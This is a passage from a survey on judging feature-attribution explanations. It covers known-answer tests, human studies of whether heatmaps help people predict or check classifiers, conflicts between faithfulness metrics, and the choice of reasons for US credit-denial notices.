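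$$\left|\,w\cdot m^{(j)}\right|\ge\alpha\quad\text{for every important feature } j .$$

The condition places no limit on unimportant features, so a method can satisfy it by giving every feature a high value, as with AUR. Whether a method satisfies it also depends on the model. Suppose there are two features, α is 0.5, and the average input is (0.5, 0.5). For a model with coefficients 2 and 0, the method gives both features an attribution of 1, so recall is perfect even though the model ignores the second feature. For a model with coefficients 2 and −2, the same method gives both features an attribution of 0 and misses both.

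Adding precision to the objective rules out high values for unimportant features. But a method with the best possible precision does not always have the best possible recall, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau claim it must. If two features matter and the method finds only one, with no false alarms, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so a designer has to optimise both.

Some choices work for every linear model. If the average input is (0.5, 0) for the first feature and (0, 0.5) for the second, each attribution is half the feature's coefficient, so suitable thresholds separate important features from unimportant ones whatever the coefficients are. Varying one feature between 0 and 1 while holding the other at zero can produce these averages. But tests on linear models would not reveal that this method fails on a model that multiplies its two features. One feature is always zero, so the product is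 also zero, and both features get an attribution of 0 even though the output depends on both.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the idea to ReLU networks, a common type that divides the input space into regions and behaves like a different linear model in each. They treat each region's coefficients as its known answer and sum recall over all regions. They give a condition that would make recall perfect in every region at once, but sometimes no choice of weights can meet it. Using the coefficients as the answer also assumes that importance means the local slope of the output. Tuning a method this way would favor features with large gradients, much as measuring agreement with LIME favors LIME.

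Taimeskhanov and Garreau say that the best weights generally depend on the model and that no choice is likely to be best for all models. Tuning can therefore carry over to an unknown model only to the extent that that model resembles the ones used for tuning. A developer can partly test this by tuning on one family of known models, such as additive models, and scoring the result on another, such as models with interactions. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that, before using an attribution method, developers train networks that must use a known cue and check that the method finds it.

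### What should count as correct?

Haufe and colleagues think better tests alone will not solve these problems, because most attribution methods never define what they are trying to find. LIME's inventors, for example, did not say which features it should highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know and state it as a formal problem, then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They accept that such tests validate a method only partially, because artificial data cannot cover every real situation.

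They offer one formal criterion, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the label:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y .$$

Here *e*ⱼ is the attribution of feature *j*, and the crossed symbol means "is not independent of". In the microphone example, the second recording would have to get an attribution of zero. One method, Pattern, achieves this by relating the model's output to each feature separately. The output *y* varies with the first recording but is unrelated to the second, so Pattern gives them attributions of 1 and 0.

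Haufe and colleagues consider this property necessary for checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. For instance, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may be using the attribute to judge applicants or to remove the attribute's influence from other features. An attribution that cannot distinguish these two uses could mislead a regulator.

One reply is that the property describes the data, whereas faithfulness is about the model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to know every feature the model uses, to remove the rest. That developer needs the list to include the second microphone. If someone disconnects it because its attribution is zero, the model's output will contain all of the hum.

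The statistical association property can also exclude features that matter for the label. In Puli and colleagues' example of patients with chest pain, a blood test determines which of two scans predicts the outcome. The test alone is independent of the outcome, so a method with this property would have to give it no importance, even though predicting the outcome as well as possible requires it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that suppressors mislead many methods but still aims to measure the importance of features in combination, which it argues requires knowing how the features cause one another.

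These objections apply more to the criterion than to the demand for formal definitions. The blood test and the second microphone are each independent of the label, but each improves the prediction when combined with other features. A designer has to decide what the list of important features is for before calculating precision or recall, because that purpose determines whether either feature belongs on it.

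## Do people decide better with higher-scoring explanations?

People usually want an explanation because they have a task to do. If methods with better scores also made people better at such tasks, the scores would have a practical justification even where their theory is weak. This is why Zhou and Shah proposed judging explanations by their measurable usefulness. Researchers have measured usefulness in four main ways:

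- In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In a variant, counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and predicts the output after an edit.
- In error detection, a person sees the model's answer and judges whether it is correct.
- In a search for spurious cues, a person judges whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.
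- In a joint decision, a person makes the final choice with the model's help, and researchers compare the result with what the person or the model achieves alone.

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them understand a model, though they are easier to collect than test results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model correctly. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

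Automated metrics do not predict people's ratings well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports only weak correlations between the two for explanations that show how an input would have to change to get a different output. Ratings measure what people like, so it remains open whether the metrics predict what people can do.

### Why an accurate ranking may not help

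An accurate explanation can be too hard to read. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out that a list of all a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but too complex for anyone to use. In a pilot study for *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tried gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, and dropped all three because the heatmaps were too noisy.

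A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the output, but not which property of that part mattered. If the heatmap for a fox covers the ears, the model may be responding to their shape, their size or their colour. A single heatmap also doesn't show how regions combine. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a goldfinch that a network recognises confidently from any of three regions. Someone who sees only one heatmap cannot tell that each region is enough on its own.

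Users sometimes need to know something different from what the explanation shows. For example, a doctor may not be able to tell reliably from a SHAP value whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would lower the predicted risk, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed.

An explanation can also persuade people to accept an answer without helping them judge it. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw a classifier's heatmaps tended to accept its labels more often. When the researchers subtly altered dog photographs to fool the classifier, the heatmaps tended to make people agree with its wrong labels.

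### Do the scores predict which methods help?

Early studies tested whether attributions help at all. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on film reviews and on census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. The new inputs came without explanations, so an explanation could not reveal the model's output. Half the model's outputs were wrong, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

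Across the forward and counterfactual tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way. On the reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1 point, with an interval of about 10 points either way. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on either dataset. With intervals this wide, the tests could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

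Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that heatmaps helped people learn some of the image features an image classifier was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with a ranking metric. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three tests. Each person studied five images with the model's predictions and, in all but one group, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the whole process twice with new examples. One group saw generic heatmaps, which mark whatever stands out in an image and do not use the model.

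The first test used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the second used leaves from two plant families, and the third used two species of fox that a network often confused. The table gives each method's utility, which is the accuracy of people who trained with its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without any. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

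| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Generic | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Some of the gains were large. In the last round of the husky test, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had trained without heatmaps. In the last round of the leaf test, people who had trained with SmoothGrad did best, at 86%, compared with 79% for those without heatmaps. No method helped in the fox test.

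The deletion score did not predict these differences. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful for huskies and leaves, and Colin and colleagues describe the overall relation as weak and possibly negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that usefulness was predicted no better by the insertion area or by μFidelity, which measures how well the attributions of random sets of pixels correlate with the effect of removing them.

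Each test compared only six methods, and in the fox test the explanations gave no benefit that a score could predict. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence that raising a deletion score makes explanations less useful, but they show that the score didn't help in choosing a method in these tests. Usefulness also depended on the task. The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods for huskies but one of the two most useful for leaves.

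The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart once a heatmap draws attention to them, but the ears of two foxes are not. Colin and colleagues conclude that people in the fox test needed to know what the model responded to, which no heatmap could show them, however faithful it was. They found the link between similarity and failure after the fact, in only three tests, so it still needs to be tested directly.

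Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, in effect ran an insertion test on people. They showed 62 online workers photographs of happy and angry faces, starting with the top 5% of pixels and revealing more in steps up to 60%. People recognised the emotion soonest with guided backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network's layers, and last with the plain gradient. The three methods had no consistent order when ranked by the classifier's accuracy on the same partial images.

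The experiment shows that the same pixels can be informative for a person and not for a model. But it measures whether people can recognise a smile, which they can do without understanding the classifier. A method that always outlined the eyes and mouth would probably do well even if the classifier used something else.

#### Could the studies have missed a benefit?

*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) suggests that some studies found no effect because their measures were too crude. A true-or-false answer can be a lucky guess, and it does not show that a person's second choice was nearly right. In that work, people instead said how likely each label was. This is a fair objection to null results such as the one from the fox test. It explains less about the husky test, where the measure was sensitive enough to separate Grad-CAM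 from the other methods but the deletion score still did not predict the order of the methods.

Every comparison between methods also mixes the effect of accuracy with the effect of readability. For example, Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs and the gradient produces scattered dots, so they differ in both. If the more accurate heatmap is harder to read, the two effects on people's decisions can cancel out.

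### Changing only the accuracy of the explanation

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this problem by changing only the heatmap's accuracy and keeping its appearance the same. The experiment used 200-step time series of random fluctuations, each with an added 30-step peak (class A) or valley (class B). The fluctuations contained similar peaks and valleys, so people could not find the added one without help.

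A heatmap marked a stretch as long as the added peak or valley. In the most accurate condition, the marked stretch covered the peak or valley exactly. In the others, the researchers moved it sideways until the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Because the two stretches were equally long, the overlap is both the precision and the recall of the marked stretch. These figures exclude the noise that the researchers added to make the heatmaps look realistic. The heatmap showed where to look without revealing the class.

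The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, were told that an AI had classified the series. They practised on 20 series with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

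Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so heatmaps with a 70% overlap were almost useless. Reducing the overlap further had no detectable effect, and the data rule out an additional accuracy loss of 10 percentage points or more. The fall in accuracy between 85% and 70% overlap was statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain.

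The same improvement in a score can therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on the starting score. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70%, for example, would bring users no visible benefit.

Even perfect heatmaps, with a 100% overlap, did not help everyone. 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern. Some people described only the coloured areas and never mentioned the curve underneath, so they may not have understood what the heatmap was for.

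People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With a 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although hardly anyone could predict what it would do.

The study by Baer and colleagues is the best evidence that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to help people predict a model. However, it used an artificial task with no real model, and the heatmaps had only one kind of error, a sideways shift. A real attribution might mark most of the right steps and a few scattered wrong ones, which could do less harm. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether inaccurate heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people who trained with the generic heatmap did slightly worse than people without heatmaps in two of the three tests.

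### Catching a model's mistakes

Accuracy may matter less when people judge the model's answer instead of predicting it. Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw one kind of explanation. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were altered to fool the classifier. Half the participants saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and half saw dogs of 120 breeds.

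| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

One heatmap was made without the classifier, by a separate network that finds the most prominent object in a photograph. It therefore cannot faithfully show which inputs matter to the classifier, but people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM.

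The same happened when Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur in practice. On ImageNet, the classifier alone, accepting its own labels when its confidence was above a threshold, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. All three kinds of heatmap, including the one that ignores the classifier, improved on the classifier alone by about 6 to 8 points, so part of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the main object. On dogs, where most people lacked the knowledge to spot an error, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

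Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for the heatmaps, and no correlation was higher than 0.22. All three scores test plausibility, because they measure how well a heatmap matches a box that people drew around the object. The result therefore doesn't show whether deletion or insertion scores correlate with people's accuracy.

Most participants in these studies were not specialists, which could explain some of the failures. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7%. The groups are tiny, but experience with heatmaps did not obviously prevent the failures.

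The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found that other types of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps in direct comparisons, although heatmaps designed for a particular application did better than standard ones. It also describes a diagnostic study by Jungmann and colleagues in which heatmaps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate. Diagnoses became more accurate when heatmaps were shown with the AI's predictions and scores, but that improvement could have come from the predictions.

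### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Developers often use attributions to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works, using classifiers trained on images in which one class carried a cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal classifiers that ignored the cues.

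They first compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, the results were:

| Method | Faulty classifier | Normal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag when the classifier relied on it, so it would score highest on a test with planted cues. It was also the most likely to mark the tag when the classifier ignored it. A known-answer score calculated only on models that use the cue would miss these false alarms.

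The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept the user chooses in advance, and the third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

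| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know what to look for. SmoothGrad may have had a smaller effect, since people without a warning were less willing to recommend the faulty classifier with it than with no explanation. But their median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so they may have hesitated without finding the fault.

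Heatmaps did reveal the background bias in the husky test, probably because every photograph had a background. But a hospital tag may appear in only a few X-rays, and heatmaps of the others will look normal. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attributions to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The developer should compute attributions for the class that the cue is supposed to indicate, on images that contain the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may also reveal unknown cues.

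### Best-scoring explanations and people

None of these studies compared a ranking optimised for deletion or insertion area with lower-scoring rankings displayed the same way, though two came close.

Extremal Perturbation, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, searches for the pixels that give the highest confidence in the predicted class when only a fixed share of the image is visible. It combines the results for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the pixels into one heatmap, so it optimises something very close to sufficiency. On ImageNet, its users were slightly more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score, but it was not significantly better than the other heatmaps. On dogs, its users were significantly less accurate than people without an explanation, by 5 points. The study did not report deletion or insertion scores for it, so we don't know how far its heatmaps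 were from the optimum.

Shitole and colleagues used beam search, as Zhou and Shah later did for text. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of photographs, compared with about 50% when Grad-CAM chose the patches. Many photographs had more than one such set.

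They showed people these sets as a graph. Each starting point is a region that is enough for a confident prediction, and each branch shows how the confidence changes when one patch is removed. In a study, 100 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which one the classifier would score higher. They were right significantly more often with the graph than with either of two ordinary kinds of heatmap.

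The success may be due more to the display than to the search. The graph shows the classifier's confidence for several partly covered images, which is almost exactly what people had to predict. People also did better with the full graph than with the starting regions alone, although the search had found those regions in the same way. To test metric-optimal rankings directly, a study could show people the results of TRACE or Ra-NEM and of Grad-CAM with the same colours, resolution and share of marked pixels.

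### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose testing explanations on a simulated user first. Their procedure, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. Collect examples of what a participant would see, such as an input with its SHAP values, and pair each with the correct answer to the participant's question.
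2. Train a second machine-learning model, the agent, to give the correct answer from that information.
3. Test the agent on new examples. High accuracy means that the information is enough to answer the question, at least for a machine.

Unlike a deletion score, this test depends on the task. Chen and colleagues ran two tasks with agents and with 20 online workers for each explanation. One task was to judge whether raising a particular feature would raise the model's output. The other was to judge whether the model's training data contained a systematic error, in which an average had replaced some people's true ages. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the curves serve as its explanation.

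| Task and explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature, LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of raising a feature, SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of raising a feature, GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature, no explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the data, SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Error in the data, GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Error in the data, LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
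| Error in the data, model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly identified which explanations would help people. LIME was best for the first task and SHAP and GAM were best for the second, so no score that ignores the task could have picked the best method for both. However, the agents were far more accurate than the people, and small differences between agents did not carry over to people. Chen and colleagues advise using the agents to choose which explanations to test with people, not as a replacement for those tests.

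Their third comparison is weaker than it looks. They trained agents on forward simulation and compared them with the students of Hase and Bansal. LIME scored highest with both, at 100% for the agent and 82% for the students. But the agent was given an explanation of each test input, whereas the students in the forward test were not. LIME's explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so the agent could have output that estimate as its answer. The 82% also combines the students' results from the forward and counterfactual tests.

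More generally, a simulated user can learn any code that links explanations to answers, so it could give an encoding explanation a perfect score. Hiding the explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did with people, would prevent this in forward simulation. Unlike people, simulated users also have no prior beliefs about dogs or diseases, do not tire or forget, and cannot trust a model too much. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because if a simulated user with plenty of training examples cannot answer the question from an explanation, people probably can't either.

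## How can a metric be justified for a particular decision?

If the best explanation depends on the task, the choice of metric should too. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90 individual metrics. Some of the 41 groups test qualities other than faithfulness, such as how short an explanation is or how much computing it needs, but a developer who wants to measure faithfulness still has many options and, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, no agreed standard for choosing among them.

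Shanklin and colleagues propose justifying the choice of metric by asking what an explanation is assumed to mean under each metric, and then whether the people who use the explanation need it to mean that.

### What an explanation means

An attribution is a list of numbers, which is neither true nor false until someone says what the numbers mean. In the four-word film review, the numbers could be a prediction, a ranking or a way to select words. Even a selected set of words could mean either that the output depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it.

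According to Shanklin and colleagues, every metric settles the meaning through three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right],$$

where *e* is the explanation, ν determines which comparisons ω the test makes, ℓ gives each comparison a value, and 𝒜 combines the values, usually by averaging. They express eight existing metrics in this form, and each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table shows three of them.

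| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the features | The output moves as far as the attribution predicts | Average squared error |
| Comprehensiveness | One input, without the selected features | The output falls | None, since there is only one comparison |
| Insertion area | A blurred input with more and more top features restored | The output is high | Average over all steps |

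Changing one of these choices can change what a metric measures. AOPC gives a higher score when changing the top features lowers the output. The "prediction gap on important features", another of the eight, gives a higher score when the output moves in either direction. A measurement that strongly lowers a patient's predicted risk of death therefore belongs near the top of the ranking under the prediction gap metric but not under AOPC.

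### A proof that metrics can conflict

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each put a different explanation first. Their example is a model with four features, *a* to *d*. Its output is 20 when all four are present and 0 when at most one is. These are the other outputs that the proof uses:

| Present | *a*, *b* | *b*, *c* | *c*, *d* | *a*, *d* | all but *a* | all but *b* | all but *c* | all but *d* |
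|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

They then score three attributions. Infidelity tests the values by removing one feature at a time, and the other two metrics test the two features with the highest values.

| Values for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
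| 12, 3, 2, 1 | *a*, *b* | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | *b*, *c* | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | *c*, *d* | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively, so the first attribution predicts these changes perfectly. But it has the worst sufficiency, because *a* and *b* alone produce an output of only 1. The third attribution has the best comprehensiveness, because removing *c* and *d* leaves *a* and *b*, which produce that same output of 1.

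Adding a feature never lowers the output in this model, so the conflict does not depend on features that work against the prediction. Dividing all the outputs and attribution values by 20 would turn the outputs into probabilities without changing any of the rankings. The proof shows only that such conflicts are possible. The comparisons on real models, where the winner often changed with the metric, are evidence that they are common.

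### Measurement error or an incomplete requirement?

Shanklin and colleagues think that faithfulness metrics disagree mostly because they measure different things, rather than because some are inaccurate. Similarly, two lists of the world's largest cities may disagree because one uses population and the other uses area, and more careful measurement would not make them agree.

One of their reasons is that the metrics define different quantities. In the four-feature example, every score is exact, so a better procedure would have no error to remove. Their other reason does not depend on the framework. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can judge accuracy without a definite claim to check. Neither an attribution nor a set of words comes with such a claim, so the demand for a "faithful" explanation is incomplete until someone specifies the claim. They credit Jacovi and Goldberg with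 a similar view.

Shanklin and colleagues think researchers agree about what faithfulness is, whereas people disagree about what fairness is. Their reason is that all eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. However, the metrics agree partly because the framework admits only those that work this way. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and would also leave out Zhang and McMillan's test of whether the top pixels acted through the same internal features as the original prediction. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal steps would disagree with Shanklin and colleagues about what faithfulness is.

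Shanklin and colleagues give the replacement value as an example of a choice that could be either part of the claim or a detail of measurement. If grey and blur are both meant to represent "no information", a difference between their results is a measurement problem. But if a lender compares an applicant with a typical approved customer, that customer is part of the explanation's claim.

### Could one causal standard decide?

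Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that there is a single correct standard, the true causal model of the system. This model is a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes. It predicts what will happen if someone changes a variable, which correlations alone cannot do. In Karimi's view, metrics conflict because researchers have hardly tried to find this model.

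Karimi lists six questions that explanations are meant to answer, from what generated the data to why a decision would have been different for another input. One theorem shows that the true causal model gives correct answers to all six. Another shows that any other model gives a wrong answer to at least one, but it assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. This assumption is very close to the conclusion. Karimi also accepts that the true model is an ideal that researchers can rarely obtain.

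Even a complete causal model would not show which of the metrics in Shanklin and colleagues' proof to use. The full table of outputs gives the exact effect of removing or keeping any set of features, but the three metrics still have three different winners. Someone has to decide which of those effects matters. Karimi comes close to accepting this by writing that the causal detail an explanation needs depends on the user's objective.

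Causal standards also differ. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that LIME matches only a model's inputs and outputs, so it reveals nothing about the causal steps in between. Karimi's standard also covers causes outside the model, which matter when people act on an explanation. For example, a borrower who takes out a loan to pay off a credit card uses less of the card's limit but also adds a new credit inquiry to the record. A test that changes one input at a time would miss the second effect.

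### The reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to loan applications in the United States. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires lenders there to give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision or tell them how to request those reasons. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal reason or reasons. Saying that the applicant's total score was too low is not enough.

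The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored and include every principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers listing more than four unlikely to help.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), reports that from July 21, 2026, Regulation B no longer covers "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral policy harms a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to give reasons remains, as does the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. In 2025, the CFPB withdrew guidance that the duty to give reasons applies in full to complex algorithms,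 but this did not change the rule or its official interpretation.

These rules exclude some metrics. Infidelity, for example, cannot be used because it tests numerical values, and a notice names factors without giving them values. The rules do not say how to choose the factors, but the CFPB describes two acceptable methods and allows others with substantially similar results. One method finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who barely passed, and the other compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional points system. A machine-learning model may have no such scores, because the effect of one factor can depend on another.

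#### Shapley values for credit decisions

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for such models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method works as follows:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice could name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The difference is in the predicted log-odds of default.
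4. Name the factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues work out which metric this method maximises. Let *N* be the set of *k* factors in a notice. The test repeatedly picks a random group of factors *D*, changes them to the reference profile and records how far the log-odds *s* fall. The metric is the correlation between this fall and the share of the named factors that were in the group:

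$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\;\frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right).$$

With *m* factors in total, the probability of picking a particular group is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)} .$$

Among notices of the same length, the one with the largest Shapley values always has the highest correlation. The method therefore solves this metric in Zhou and Shah's sense, but that is not a reason to choose the metric.

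#### A joint effect that disappears from the notice

Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice that lists the two factors with the highest values would therefore list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

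Shanklin and colleagues use this example to question the Shapley ranking. Scoring three possible notices in four ways shows how much depends on the metric:

| Factors in the notice | Mean Shapley value | Mean fall if only one is corrected | Fall if both are corrected | Rise if only these two are adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History, utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
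| Utilisation, late payments | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3 |

The first notice is best by Shapley value and by the last column, which corresponds to sufficiency. Its correlation is 0.69, against 0.43 and 0.60 for the other two. The second is best if the applicant can correct only one factor. The third is best under comprehensiveness, because correcting utilisation removes the whole joint effect and also correcting history would add nothing.

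The purposes of the notice help us choose between these results. It is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions, and to help applicants improve their applications and find errors. If the applicant's utilisation is recorded wrongly, an applicant who receives the first notice has no reason to check it. This is a reason to score each factor by the effect of correcting it alone.

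But that method counts the joint effect twice, so the four effects add up to 13.5 although the total difference is 9.5. It also fails when either of two adverse factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. For these reasons, Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement for the Shapley ranking. They conclude that anyone who uses the ranking must explain why dividing up the joint effect should decide what applicants learn.

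*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a measure called responsibility that gives credit in both cases. A factor's responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+|\Gamma|},$$

where Γ is the smallest set of other factors that someone must change first so that changing this factor reverses the decision. Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the cut-off for approval. Correcting history or utilisation alone would lead to approval, so each has a responsibility of 1. Late payments and inquiries each get 1/2, because the applicant would have to correct both. If an either-or penalty were the only obstacle to approval, both of its factors would also get 1/2 instead of nothing.

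Responsibility fits the purpose of helping applicants, but it often produces ties. If the applicant were only 2 above the cut-off, correcting any of the four factors would be enough, and all four would have a responsibility of 1. The lender could name all four here, but with dozens of factors it would need a way to choose among them.

#### Compared with whom?

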